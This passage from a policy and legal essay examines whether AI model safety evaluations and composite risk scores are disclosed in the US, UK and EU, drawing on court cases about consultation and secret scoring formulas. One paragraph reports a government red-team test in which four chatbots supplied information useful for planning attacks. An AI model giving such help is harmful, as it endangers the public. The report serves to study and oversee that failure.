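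To justify withholding the framework, the government cites national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privileges that protect presidential communications and internal deliberation. It withholds the messages about trusted partners partly as confidential commercial information, because it compiled the names from companies' customer lists.

The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what the White House said in August. The executive order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework, and when Axios asked about publication, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework may include some classified details, or the government may have classified it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim in the documents it reviewed.

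Even if a court required the framework to be published, readers might not learn how the government scores a model. The framework is seven pages long, and the order requires it to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and the choice of partners, which leaves little room for anything else. Any weights are more likely to be in the classified benchmarking process. But developers could still learn from the framework how to request a review and what officials may do with the results.

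### The US testing centre stops publishing

Before the order, the main government tester was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit of the Commerce Department. It was still expanding in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House then told the centre to take down its announcement of that work, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

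The same article, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that in June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* credits the Wall Street Journal with the original report. The centre continued to test models internally, but the public no longer received its reports on what individual models could do and how they compared.

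The agencies finished the framework in August, and members of Congress started asking that month why the centre's reports had stopped. But the centre had not resumed publication by November, when the Associated Press reported on it in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. By then, it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director.

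Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit AI companies. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

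The two concerns are connected, because outsiders can more easily tolerate a less independent tester if they can read its work. If the centre published its component scores and methods, a researcher could notice when a conclusion didn't follow from the evidence. Without them, readers couldn't tell whether officials had made a change for political reasons or the testers had made it for scientific ones.

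A government report on AI agents would have to explain what its testers counted as success, in addition to giving final scores. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking is correct can miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way.

The White House Accord does not provide the information missing from the centre's reports. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports a December timetable for carrying out the accord, but the timetable concerns oversight of the companies, not publication of the government's own tests.

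### What Britain publishes

Like its American counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation. It has no legal power to block a release, but it publishes research and some results from its tests of named models.

Its best-known early example was a joint project with the US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute. In November 2024, the two bodies published a report on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported separately on biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards, and compared the results with those of earlier models. They published a report on OpenAI's o1 in December.

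The reports describe the tests and how the evaluators ran them, so readers can see component results and much of the scoring method. They don't combine the four areas into an overall score, so there are no weights between areas to disclose. The British institute has said since it was founded that it does not aim to declare any system safe. The developer or reader has to decide whether strong safeguards make up for a worrying result in cybersecurity.

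The institute did not name the five models whose results it published in May 2024. Readers could see how the models differed on each kind of test, but could not use the results to question the release of a particular one. The institute also keeps some of its test questions private. Outsiders can build similar tests with Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations, but they can't repeat the private ones.

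Publication can also come too late to affect a release. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet in October 2024, about four weeks before the joint report came out, so the public could not use the findings before the release, although Anthropic had an opportunity to.

### The EU's power under Article 92

The EU has the strongest formal power to evaluate models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has obtained from the developer are not enough to show whether the developer is complying with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

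The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It must tell the developer the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, and set a deadline. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 does not require an evaluation before a model is released, so the AI Office may evaluate a model long after people have started using it, or never. But an evaluation can have serious consequences, because Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market.

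The Article does not require publication of component results, scoring rules or conclusions, and the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. An evaluation could therefore contribute to a model's withdrawal without the public seeing the scores.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cooperation | Voluntary under the June 2026 order | Voluntary | Compulsory when the Commission requests access |
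| Component results | The centre stopped publishing them in June 2026 | Published for some models | No specific duty to publish |
| Scoring rules | Classified for the new cyber benchmarks | Methods described, some tests private | No specific duty to publish |
| Conclusions | No duty to publish | Findings by type of risk, with no overall safety verdict | No specific duty to publish |

### Secret tests and secret criteria

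Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a security test secret. Canada's guidance already allows evaluators to withhold attack methods and some test questions. A precise threshold is also sensitive, because a developer could adjust a model to score just below it. And under a voluntary system, a company may refuse to hand over an unreleased model if its rivals could learn about it from the results.

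The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders cannot check the logic behind a verdict if the framework is hidden. In the longer text carried by Homeland Security News Wire, it accepts that details useful for a cyberattack should stay classified, but argues that these restrictions should be narrow. It sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria.

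Cato's distinction is persuasive, though "criteria" is too broad a term. A list of the skills being tested would not help an attacker much, but the exact score at which a model becomes covered might help a developer evade the review. Naming the trusted partners could reveal a company's customers or give hackers a list of targets with early access to a powerful model. The government could publish its rules for choosing partners without naming them.

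Unpublished criteria also make it hard to tell whether the government treats companies equally. If it cleared one company's model within a week and asked another to limit access for a month, the second model might be better at hacking, or the first company might have better political connections. Cato notes that suspicion of favoritism can arise whether the government approves a model or restricts it. Secrecy therefore also harms officials who have applied their criteria fairly, because they can't prove it.

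Smaller companies have a more immediate complaint about the private framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports critics' warning that the government may be deciding who gets a head start. A large company that has attended the briefings can plan its release around the review, while a small one may not learn what the government wants until it has finished its model. Publishing the framework would remove much of this advantage without revealing the test questions.

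## Can outsiders respond before a release decision?

Whether outsiders can respond before a release decision depends mostly on who makes it. A public authority may have to follow a fair procedure, which can include telling people what it proposes and listening to their objections, but a private company releasing its own product generally has no such duty. Developers still make most release decisions, so outsiders can usually comment beforehand only if a developer invites them.

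If a government took over the release decision, courts would have some useful precedents. In cases about medicines, hospitals and cement plants, judges have ruled that people given a chance to comment must get enough information to comment usefully. One of these cases was about undisclosed sub-scores. But in all of them a public authority was already consulting people, and a voluntary review of an AI model may never include a consultation.

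### Who might want to respond

When a government tests a model, the developer is an outsider to the evaluation. It knows the model best and can tell the testers if they have set it up badly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls for regular technical discussions with the company before and during testing, and for enough time to report the results before release. This arrangement gives the developer a chance to respond but no right to do so.

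Businesses that build products on the model would notice different problems. A company that sells a medical chatbot may find that a new model refuses too many legitimate questions, and it may also lose money if a government delays the release. Its rights against the developer come mainly from their contract.

Outside experts can check whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, but before release the developer usually decides which experts get access. OpenAI let evaluators test early versions of GPT-5 under confidentiality agreements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), they needed the company's approval to publish findings from that period. They could publish without approval only after the release, and only findings from independent tests of the released model. An evaluator who found a problem before release could therefore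 warn OpenAI, but could not warn the public without its approval. As of September 2026, most outside evaluators had not worked with developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

Members of the public bear much of the risk and usually have the least technical evidence, but they can comment on weights without it. Whether loss of control should count for a third or half of a score depends partly on which harms people most want to avoid, and a cybersecurity expert has no special authority on that.

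### What makes a consultation fair

Monckton Chambers' *R (Moseley) v LB Haringey* (2014) sets out four criteria that English courts apply to consultations, which a barrister, Stephen Sedley, proposed in a 1985 case about school closures. An authority must consult while its proposal is still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. A system card published on release day would be too late to meet the first criterion.

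The UK Supreme Court approved these criteria in *R (Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). Haringey council had to consult residents on a new scheme for council tax relief. It told them about its preferred option, a cut of 18% to 22% for all claimants, but not about other ways to find the money. The court unanimously declared the consultation unlawful. It did not make the council start again, because it thought that would be disproportionate, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014).

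*Moseley* suggests that an authority consulting on a composite score may have to do more than publish its formula. In the invented example, Model A passes if the composite is an equal-weight average of its component scores, but fails if the composite is the lowest of them. If a regulator asked people only about the average, many would not realize that the choice of rule decided the outcome. The regulator might therefore have to mention the realistic alternatives it had rejected.

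Lord Wilson, who gave the main judgment, also thought consultation reflected democratic principle. UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014) explains that he considered this especially relevant to Haringey because the scheme would apply to everyone in the borough. Releasing a powerful AI model could affect even more people. But the criteria govern how an authority consults once it has a duty to consult, whether under statute or common law. They don't create a duty to consult on every important decision.

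### The drug company and the read-only model

In *Eisai Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2008), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether people with a right to comment on a calculation must be able to run it themselves.

The institute, known as NICE, advises Britain's National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. It had recommended Eisai's Alzheimer's drug, Aricept, and others of its type for mild to moderately severe cases, but then limited them to moderately severe ones. NICE relied on an economic model, a computer program that estimated the drugs' costs and benefits under a set of assumptions. The result helped determine whether the drugs met NICE's threshold for value for money, so the program served much the same purpose as a composite score.

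NICE gave the drug companies a read-only copy. They could see the formulas and the data, but they couldn't change an assumption and run the program again. Eisai asked for a fully executable copy, and NICE refused. Casemine's *Eisai Ltd v. National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*, a summary of the judgment, lists its reasons:

- The read-only copy was enough for a useful response.
- Checking the program's quality was NICE's job, not the companies'.
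- NICE owed a duty of confidentiality to the academic institution that had written the program and held the rights to it.
- Disclosure would add two to three months to the appraisal.
- No other consultee had asked for the executable copy.

Eisai lost on this point in the High Court but won on appeal. Lord Justice Richards accepted that NICE had already disclosed a remarkable amount, but thought this "cuts both ways" because it also showed how important the exercise was. Experts disagreed about how much the read-only copy hampered the companies, but nobody disputed that it ruled out a sensitivity analysis. A company could see which figure NICE had assumed, but could not test whether a slightly different one would make the drug worth buying. The court ruled that fairness entitled the companies to test the program's reliability for themselves.

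NICE's case for confidentiality was weak on the facts. The government had commissioned and paid for the program, and the companies had already promised to keep the read-only copy confidential. The appraisal was also already long, which weakened the argument about delay. Richards said a court should be "very slow" to let such administrative concerns prevent disclosure that fairness otherwise required.

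The court left the guidance in force while the companies commented. NICE had to give the executable program to all consultees, who then had 42 days to comment, according to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling*. The House of Lords refused to hear NICE's appeal. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reports that NICE then accepted it must release executable models to consultees who ask for them.

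*Eisai* does not create a general right to see how an authority makes its calculations. Richards said that fairness does not always require the disclosure of significant information. Discussing an earlier case about oral snuff, he pointed to a combination of factors, including how crucial the undisclosed advice was, how heavily the decision affected the company, and the lack of a good reason for secrecy. In 2009, the Court of Appeal distinguished *Eisai* when easyJet complained about a consultation on charges at Gatwick airport.

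### Hidden sub-scores for children's heart surgery

Five years after *Eisai*, the High Court heard a case about an actual composite score. The health service was deciding which English hospitals should perform heart surgery on children. An expert panel had assessed the hospitals' quality and produced 450 sub-scores. The committee in charge decided that Leeds should lose its unit, and it refused requests for the sub-scores.

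The court ruled against the committee in *Save Our Surgery Ltd v Joint Committee of Primary Care Trusts* (2013). The competing hospitals' scores were very close, so the court could not say that the decision would inevitably have been the same if the campaigners had been able to comment on the sub-scores.

The committee had not looked at the sub-scores either. 1 Crown Office Row's *Philip Havers QC, Jeremy Hyam and Marina Wheeler in judicial review* (2013), a note from a barristers' chambers with members on both sides of the case, reports that the court also faulted the committee for ignoring them. In a statement carried by Harrogate News, the health service called the dispute "a narrow technical point" and stressed that the consultation had drawn 77,000 responses. However, neither the public nor the committee had considered the sub-scores, which might have changed the ranking.

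### Test data behind American rules

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires US federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. Courts have also required agencies to disclose the technical data behind a proposal. The leading case is *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

In August 1971, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a limit on dust from new cement kilns. That December it adopted a limit of 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed into the kiln. More than 200 parties had commented, but they had seen only a brief summary of the tests behind the limit. Manufacturers did not receive the test details until April 1972, four months after the EPA adopted the rule.

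One manufacturer sent them to an engineer, Ralph Striker. The EPA had reported emissions of 0.202 pounds per ton from a kiln in Pennsylvania, comfortably within the limit. Striker calculated that the correct figure was about 0.404, well over the limit. The manufacturers also learned that a second kiln, in Oregon, had exceeded the proposed limit and passed only after the agency revised its test method.

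The court objected to rules based on data "known only to the agency", so it sent the rule back to the EPA and told it to answer Striker. The EPA's lawyers had argued that the tests were not the main basis for the limit, but the court held that the lawyers couldn't substitute new reasons for the ones the agency had given. A regulator that relied on a composite score could face the same problem if it later claimed that a disputed component had hardly counted, a claim that published weights would confirm or refute.

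The judges did not decide whether Striker was right. They said an agency does not have to answer every comment. An objector has to show why a mistake could have affected the result, and the rule can stay in force while the agency considers the objection.

The same court extended this approach in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008). The Federal Communications Commission had approved rules for internet service over power lines, and amateur radio operators feared interference. The commission released its staff's studies with parts blacked out. The court ruled that the commission had to disclose the hidden parts of studies it had relied on.

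Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, objected. The Administrative Procedure Act requires notice of a proposed rule's terms or subject but does not mention the studies behind it. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court had told lower courts not to impose procedures beyond the Act's. *The Path Less Travelled* (2016), an essay in the *Virginia Law Review*'s online edition, quotes Kavanaugh's complaint about the doctrine's "lack of roots" in any statutory text and agrees that the disclosure the court demanded went beyond the Act's express terms.

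This objection is serious, but a right to comment does little good if the agency can hide the evidence. Congress can avoid the problem by writing a duty to disclose that evidence into a statute, as it did for rules under the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Law Reporter (1982) describes a ruling that the EPA broke that law by leaving the basis of an eligibility test for smelters out of the public file, and by not allowing comment on economic forecasts before it finalized the rule. A future AI law could likewise require a regulator to publish component scores and weights.

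### Would these cases reach an AI score?

Suppose a British regulator had the power to refuse a release. It gave loss of control half the weight, scored Model A at 66.25, and refused its release because the pass mark was 70. It told the developer only the score and the pass mark. The developer would have a strong claim under *Eisai*, because the score decided the matter and the developer knew less than the drug companies in that case, which had at least seen the formulas. After *Save Our Surgery*, the regulator also couldn't justify withholding the rest by saying that its own officials had looked only at the total.

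The claim would be weaker if the result was not close. Since 2015, courts in England have generally had to refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. Model B passes under any weights, so keeping them secret would make no difference to its result, but Model A's developer could argue that the weights decided its result. A regulator that had run a sensitivity analysis beforehand would know which of its decisions were open to this argument.

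A member of the public challenging an approval would have more trouble than a developer challenging a refusal. The developer can point to a decision against it, but the member of the public would first have to show that the regulator had a duty to consult the public at all. A security agency could also argue that it had good reasons for secrecy and, unlike NICE, had never claimed to be open.

In the United States, outsiders' chance to respond would largely depend on whether the government adopted a general rule or decided about one model. If a new regulator adopted a standard formula for all frontier models, *Portland Cement* would probably require it to publish the studies behind the weights. A decision on a single model is not a rule, so the developer might get a hearing, but the public would not normally get a comment period. The Administrative Procedure Act also exempts military and foreign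 affairs functions from its comment requirements, and the government could try to use that exemption for a classified cyber test.

These cases may not apply to a voluntary review at all. If a developer chooses to submit a model and then delays the release because officials ask it to, the developer has formally made the decision itself. The government can say it only gave advice, which leaves a court with no order to review. A court might reject that description if the request was really a threat, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill has good reason not to sue.

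The directive that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 was mandatory, but the public comment rules probably didn't apply to it either if it rested on export controls, as Homeland Security News Wire reported. The 2018 export control law exempts decisions made under it from those rules and from the usual form of judicial review. The government also has not published its framework for voluntary reviews, so outsiders have no draft to comment on.

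### Who gets a say under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives some outsiders a formal role in three short articles:

| Group | What the articles provide | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Article 94: the exact grounds for any measure against it, and normally at least 10 working days to respond beforehand | In urgent cases the hearing can come afterwards |
| Businesses that build AI systems on the model | Article 89: a right to complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the Act | They must set out the facts, the provisions concerned and their reasons |
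| Outside experts | Article 90: the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model | Only the panel can send one, and the AI Office need not use its powers in response |
| Affected members of the public | Nothing | They have to persuade someone in another group to act |

The developer's rights come from a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks, which Article 94 applies to AI models. If the Commission restricted a model because of its composite score, the developer could argue that a single number was not enough to count as the exact grounds for the restriction, and ask for the component scores and weights.

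A business that builds on the model has a narrower right under Article 89 to complain about a breach of the Act, but not about a formula that is lawful but unwise. It may also lack the facts it needs, because the developer sends its full report to the AI Office. A business that only uses a finished AI product is not a "downstream provider", so Article 89 does not cover it.

The scientific panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for a model with systemic risk. A researcher who is not on the panel could pass evidence to a member, but has no right to a reply. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act. This works better for finished AI products than for the models they are built on, because only the Commission can enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers.

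None of these articles delays a release. The developer gets a hearing when the Commission proposes to act against it. If the AI Office does nothing and the model is released, nobody gets a hearing because no measure has been proposed. The Act therefore gives developers some protection against a mistaken restriction but gives the public no comparable chance to prevent a mistaken release.

### Do companies act on outside findings?

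Outsiders without a formal right can still publish their findings and hope the developer acts on them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026, examines how often developers visibly do so. They collected 449 reports that governments' AI institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer, on hazards that developers' own safety frameworks recognize.

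The researchers judged that 179 findings met their preset criteria for significant risk. They found no public record of a specific and proportionate company response to 154 of these (86%). A response counted only if the company documented a particular step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments were also slow to react. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

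The 86% of warnings counted as having no response may include some that companies acted on. A developer that quietly fixed a flaw would count as not having responded, and so would one that fixed it after a confidential test and never mentioned the tester. Some silence is sensible, since a detailed description of a fix can show attackers where to look. But outsiders can't distinguish a quiet fix from no fix. Casper and his co-authors recommend formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and finance.

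The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, gets companies' responses to its findings on the record. In spring 2026 it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and within 12 hours obtained information from each that could help someone plan an attack. The four companies responded in writing. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests did not support comparisons between the chatbots, so readers know not to treat the results as a ranking.

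The GAO did this without revealing its prompts or which chatbot had produced which results. But only the companies commented, and the models were already on the market. The companies also used their comments to promote their newer safeguards. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI took the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, reran them on GPT-6 Astra, and said the new model generally refused more of them. The GAO did not independently verify this.

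### Delay and strategic objections

The main drawback of a comment period is delay. Eisai and the other consultees had 42 days to examine NICE's program. The dates on Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are 39 days apart, so with a 42-day comment period, people would still have been commenting on the first model when the second was ready. Security teams would also have waited longer for tools that find software flaws, although attackers would have waited too.

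A response period can also be too short. In 2025, Eisai complained that it had been given four days to respond to late material in another appraisal. According to NICE's *Response to scrutiny letter*, Eisai argued that sending a preliminary response in time did not make the procedure fair. An outside expert might need several days just to set up a model and repeat one disputed test.

People can also object in bad faith. In *Portland Cement*, the D.C. Circuit declined to make the EPA file a separate environmental impact statement, partly because polluters could use the requirement as "a tactic of litigation and delay". An AI developer might file an overwhelming number of objections to delay a regulator's refusal, and a rival might do the same to delay a competitor's launch.

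The court's requirement that an objection be material would deal with many of these, and it is unusually easy to apply to a composite score. With equal weights, Model A passes by five points, so to reverse the verdict an objector would have to show that its three component scores are too high by more than 15 points in total. A regulator could quickly dismiss a complaint about a five-point error in biology unless there were other errors to add to it. But objectors can do this calculation themselves only if they have the component scores and weights, and without them they have little choice but to challenge everything.

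But comments can catch errors. If Striker was right, the EPA had understated emissions by half and set a limit that its own test plant could not meet. The courts in *Eisai* and *Save Our Surgery* likewise ruled on procedure, without finding that the calculations were wrong, so we can't infer from these cases how often comments expose a real mistake. They do show that a mistake in one component can be large enough to reverse a verdict, and that the authority may not find it without help.

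A regulator could get much of the benefit with less delay by consulting in two stages. It could invite everyone to comment on its formula before any model was waiting for a decision, since the formula would apply to many releases. For each model, it could then give the developer and a few independent experts a week or two to look for factual errors, with confidential access where necessary. This would not help much with a committee that had no formula, because its reasons would be new each time and people would need to see a draft of them. If a model was already helping attackers, the regulator would have to restrict it first and hear objections afterwards, as the EU's rules allow.

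## Can trade secrets or security justify withholding the weights?

A developer or a government may have good reasons to keep parts of an evaluation secret, but few of those reasons apply to the weights behind a composite score. Knowing that a developer gives loss of control half the weight in the score would not help anyone build a weapon or copy the model. Secrecy is easier to justify for the model itself, some test questions and the details of some results. Even then, the developer can often show them to an auditor or regulator without publishing them.

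### What a developer might keep secret

| | Commercial value | Danger if published | What outsiders can't check without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Very high, because it is the product | High for a dangerous model, since anyone could run it and strip out its safeguards | Whether the reported results are right |
| Test questions | Moderate, because good ones are expensive to write | High if they contain hazardous knowledge; developers could also train on them | Whether the test measures what it claims to |
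| Component scores | Moderate, because rivals and customers would learn a model's weaknesses | Usually low, but higher if the details point to an attack that works | Whether a good composite hides a bad result |
| Scoring software | High if a company sells it, otherwise modest | Usually low | Whether the calculation contains mistakes |
| Weights | High for a company that sells scores, low for most AI developers | Low, apart from the risk of gaming | Whether different weights would reverse the verdict |

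Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list sensitive assets that an auditor might see, including the model, its training data, internal tools, detailed security documents, and the model's answers in fields such as nuclear technology. Like Canada's guidance, they consider some test questions too dangerous to publish. They don't mention the weights of a composite, although "internal tools" could include scoring software.

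The weights may still have some commercial value. A developer presumably gives heavy weight to tests it finds informative, and rivals might like to know which tests those are. A security agency's weights could similarly show which skills worry it most. But a rival that copied a developer's safety weights would still have to build its own model. A credit agency's formula is more useful to a rival, who could copy it and start selling credit scores.

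Most court cases about secret scoring concern companies that sell scores, so they test the claim to secrecy where it is strongest.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

COMPAS, a program made by the American company Northpointe, estimates whether offenders will commit another crime. It rates each person from 1 to 10 on three kinds of risk, including violent reoffending. Northpointe treated the program as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighted the factors behind its scores.

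Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

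In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge his COMPAS risk scores without knowing the weights. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It pointed out that he had seen his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, so he could have corrected a factual error. The sentencing judge had seen the same report and no more, and said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

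Northpointe therefore did not have to disclose the weights to anyone. Instead, the court required any report that includes a COMPAS score to carry a written warning to judges. The warning must say that the weights are secret, that Wisconsin has not yet validated the program on its own population, and that some studies suggest the program may overrate the risk from minority offenders. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence.

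Warning a judge that the weights are secret is a poor substitute for disclosing them, because the judge still doesn't know how far to discount the score. The judge's other reasons may not be independent of the score either. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which the judge had also considered separately, so the score partly repeated evidence he already had. Without the weights, nobody could say how much. The two sides couldn't even agree on whether COMPAS treated gender as a risk factor, as Loomis said, or only compared men with other men, as the state said.

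Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". Her colleagues had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief about how the program worked. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

Outsiders could still test COMPAS by its results. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cites a ProPublica analysis of data from 10,000 defendants in Florida, which found that the program wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed this, but both sides had evidence to argue about because thousands of the program's predictions could be compared with what happened later. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes to compare with developers' safety scores, so outsiders have to judge a composite for catastrophic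 risk mainly by how it works. Keeping the formula secret therefore hinders outside scrutiny more for AI than it did for COMPAS.

### Teacher ratings that nobody could check

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers on their teaching practice, their professional conduct and their students' performance. The weights were known, with student performance counting for 50% of the rating from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15. But the district bought its main student-performance score from SAS, a software company that would not reveal its formula to the teachers or the district.

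SAS's program compared the progress of a teacher's students with the state average and divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A teacher who scored below −2 received the lowest of five ratings, so scores of −2.01 and −1.99 led to different ratings, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them. The district's goal was to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and a quarter of those teachers left in 2013–14.

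In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' main due process claim go ahead. The school district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and it had never checked the work of SAS, the company that calculated them. The teachers' expert saw much more of the code than a teacher could, but he couldn't reproduce the scores either. Because the program compared teachers with each other, an error in one score could change all the others, so a teacher needed everyone's data to check her own score. A composite that scales each AI model against other models would have the same problem.

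The judge relied on a 1982 ruling about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. The controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and had been able to question its director. But their urine samples no longer existed, and an appeals court held that they should have had the chance to test the samples themselves. Readers of a system card are in roughly the same position when it describes a test nobody else can repeat, because they know how the test was done but can't check the result.

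SAS did not have to disclose anything. The judge wrote that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that deny due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The ruling came before trial, and the district said it had already ended its contract with SAS. The judge also rejected the claim that the ratings were irrational, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". So a government may find it harder to defend a formula that nobody can check than a bad formula that people can check.

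The Houston case also shows the risk of relying too much on published weights. Teachers knew that student performance made up half their rating, but they couldn't check the score that received this weight. They also alleged that supervisors had to match their ratings of classroom teaching to SAS's scores. If so, the scores had more influence than their official weight. The district denied having such a policy, and the judge found enough evidence on both sides for a real dispute.

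### A credit score in Austria

An Austrian mobile phone company refused to give a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency replied that its trade secrets protected it from saying more.

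The company gave CK a confusing explanation. It said it had given "equal weighting" to certain facts about her, and it sent her a score that made her credit look very good. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that this information didn't match the real assessment. A court-appointed expert thought CK needed the formula, her value for each factor, the ranges of data that received the same value, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

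In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union gave CK a right to an explanation, though not necessarily to everything on the expert's list. The agency had to explain in plain terms "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula alone would not be enough, because it would not be concise or easy to understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

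If the agency believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the authority or a court, which would weigh the interests and decide how much CK could see. The ruling also prevents Austria from applying a law that generally denied people access whenever that access would compromise a trade secret.

If a composite score is a weighted average, a developer can reveal the weights by explaining how different data would change the score. Suppose the developer in the invented example says that Model A scored 75 overall and would have scored 70 if its loss-of-control score had been 15 points lower. A reader can divide 5 by 15 to find that loss of control has a weight of one-third.

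To protect its weights as a trade secret, a developer would also have to meet the EU's legal definition, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes. The information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Many AI developers would have difficulty meeting the second condition because they sell models, not safety scores. They might also have difficulty meeting the first if anyone could calculate the weights from a few published results.

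### Why these rights don't extend to the public

Loomis, the Houston teachers and CK all challenged scores about themselves. Loomis could invoke due process because he faced prison. The teachers first had to show a protected property interest in their jobs, and CK relied on her right of access to her own personal data. A safety score for an AI model is not about any member of the public, even if the model's release could harm millions of people. The constitutional right to due process is also a limit on governments, so it wouldn't normally apply to a company that scores and releases its own product.

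The parties' roles also differ. Northpointe, SAS and Dun & Bradstreet each scored other people and kept the formula from them. An AI developer that scores its own model already knows the formula and withholds it from the people who bear the risk. If a government scored the model with a secret formula, the developer would be in much the same position as the Houston teachers. It might have a due process claim if it could show a protected interest in releasing the model, but the public would still have no such claim.

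However, a regulator could adopt some of the courts' reasoning without giving anyone a new right. It could insist, as in CK's case, that a company is not the final judge of its own claim to secrecy. It could also follow the Houston judge by letting a developer keep its weights secret but refusing to accept the composite score as evidence that the model is safe.

### Evidence for everyone, or access for auditors?

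Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that third-party investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that outsiders can judge it themselves. She calls this "evidence transparency". She accepts that scientists will have to trust an evaluator not to lie outright, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

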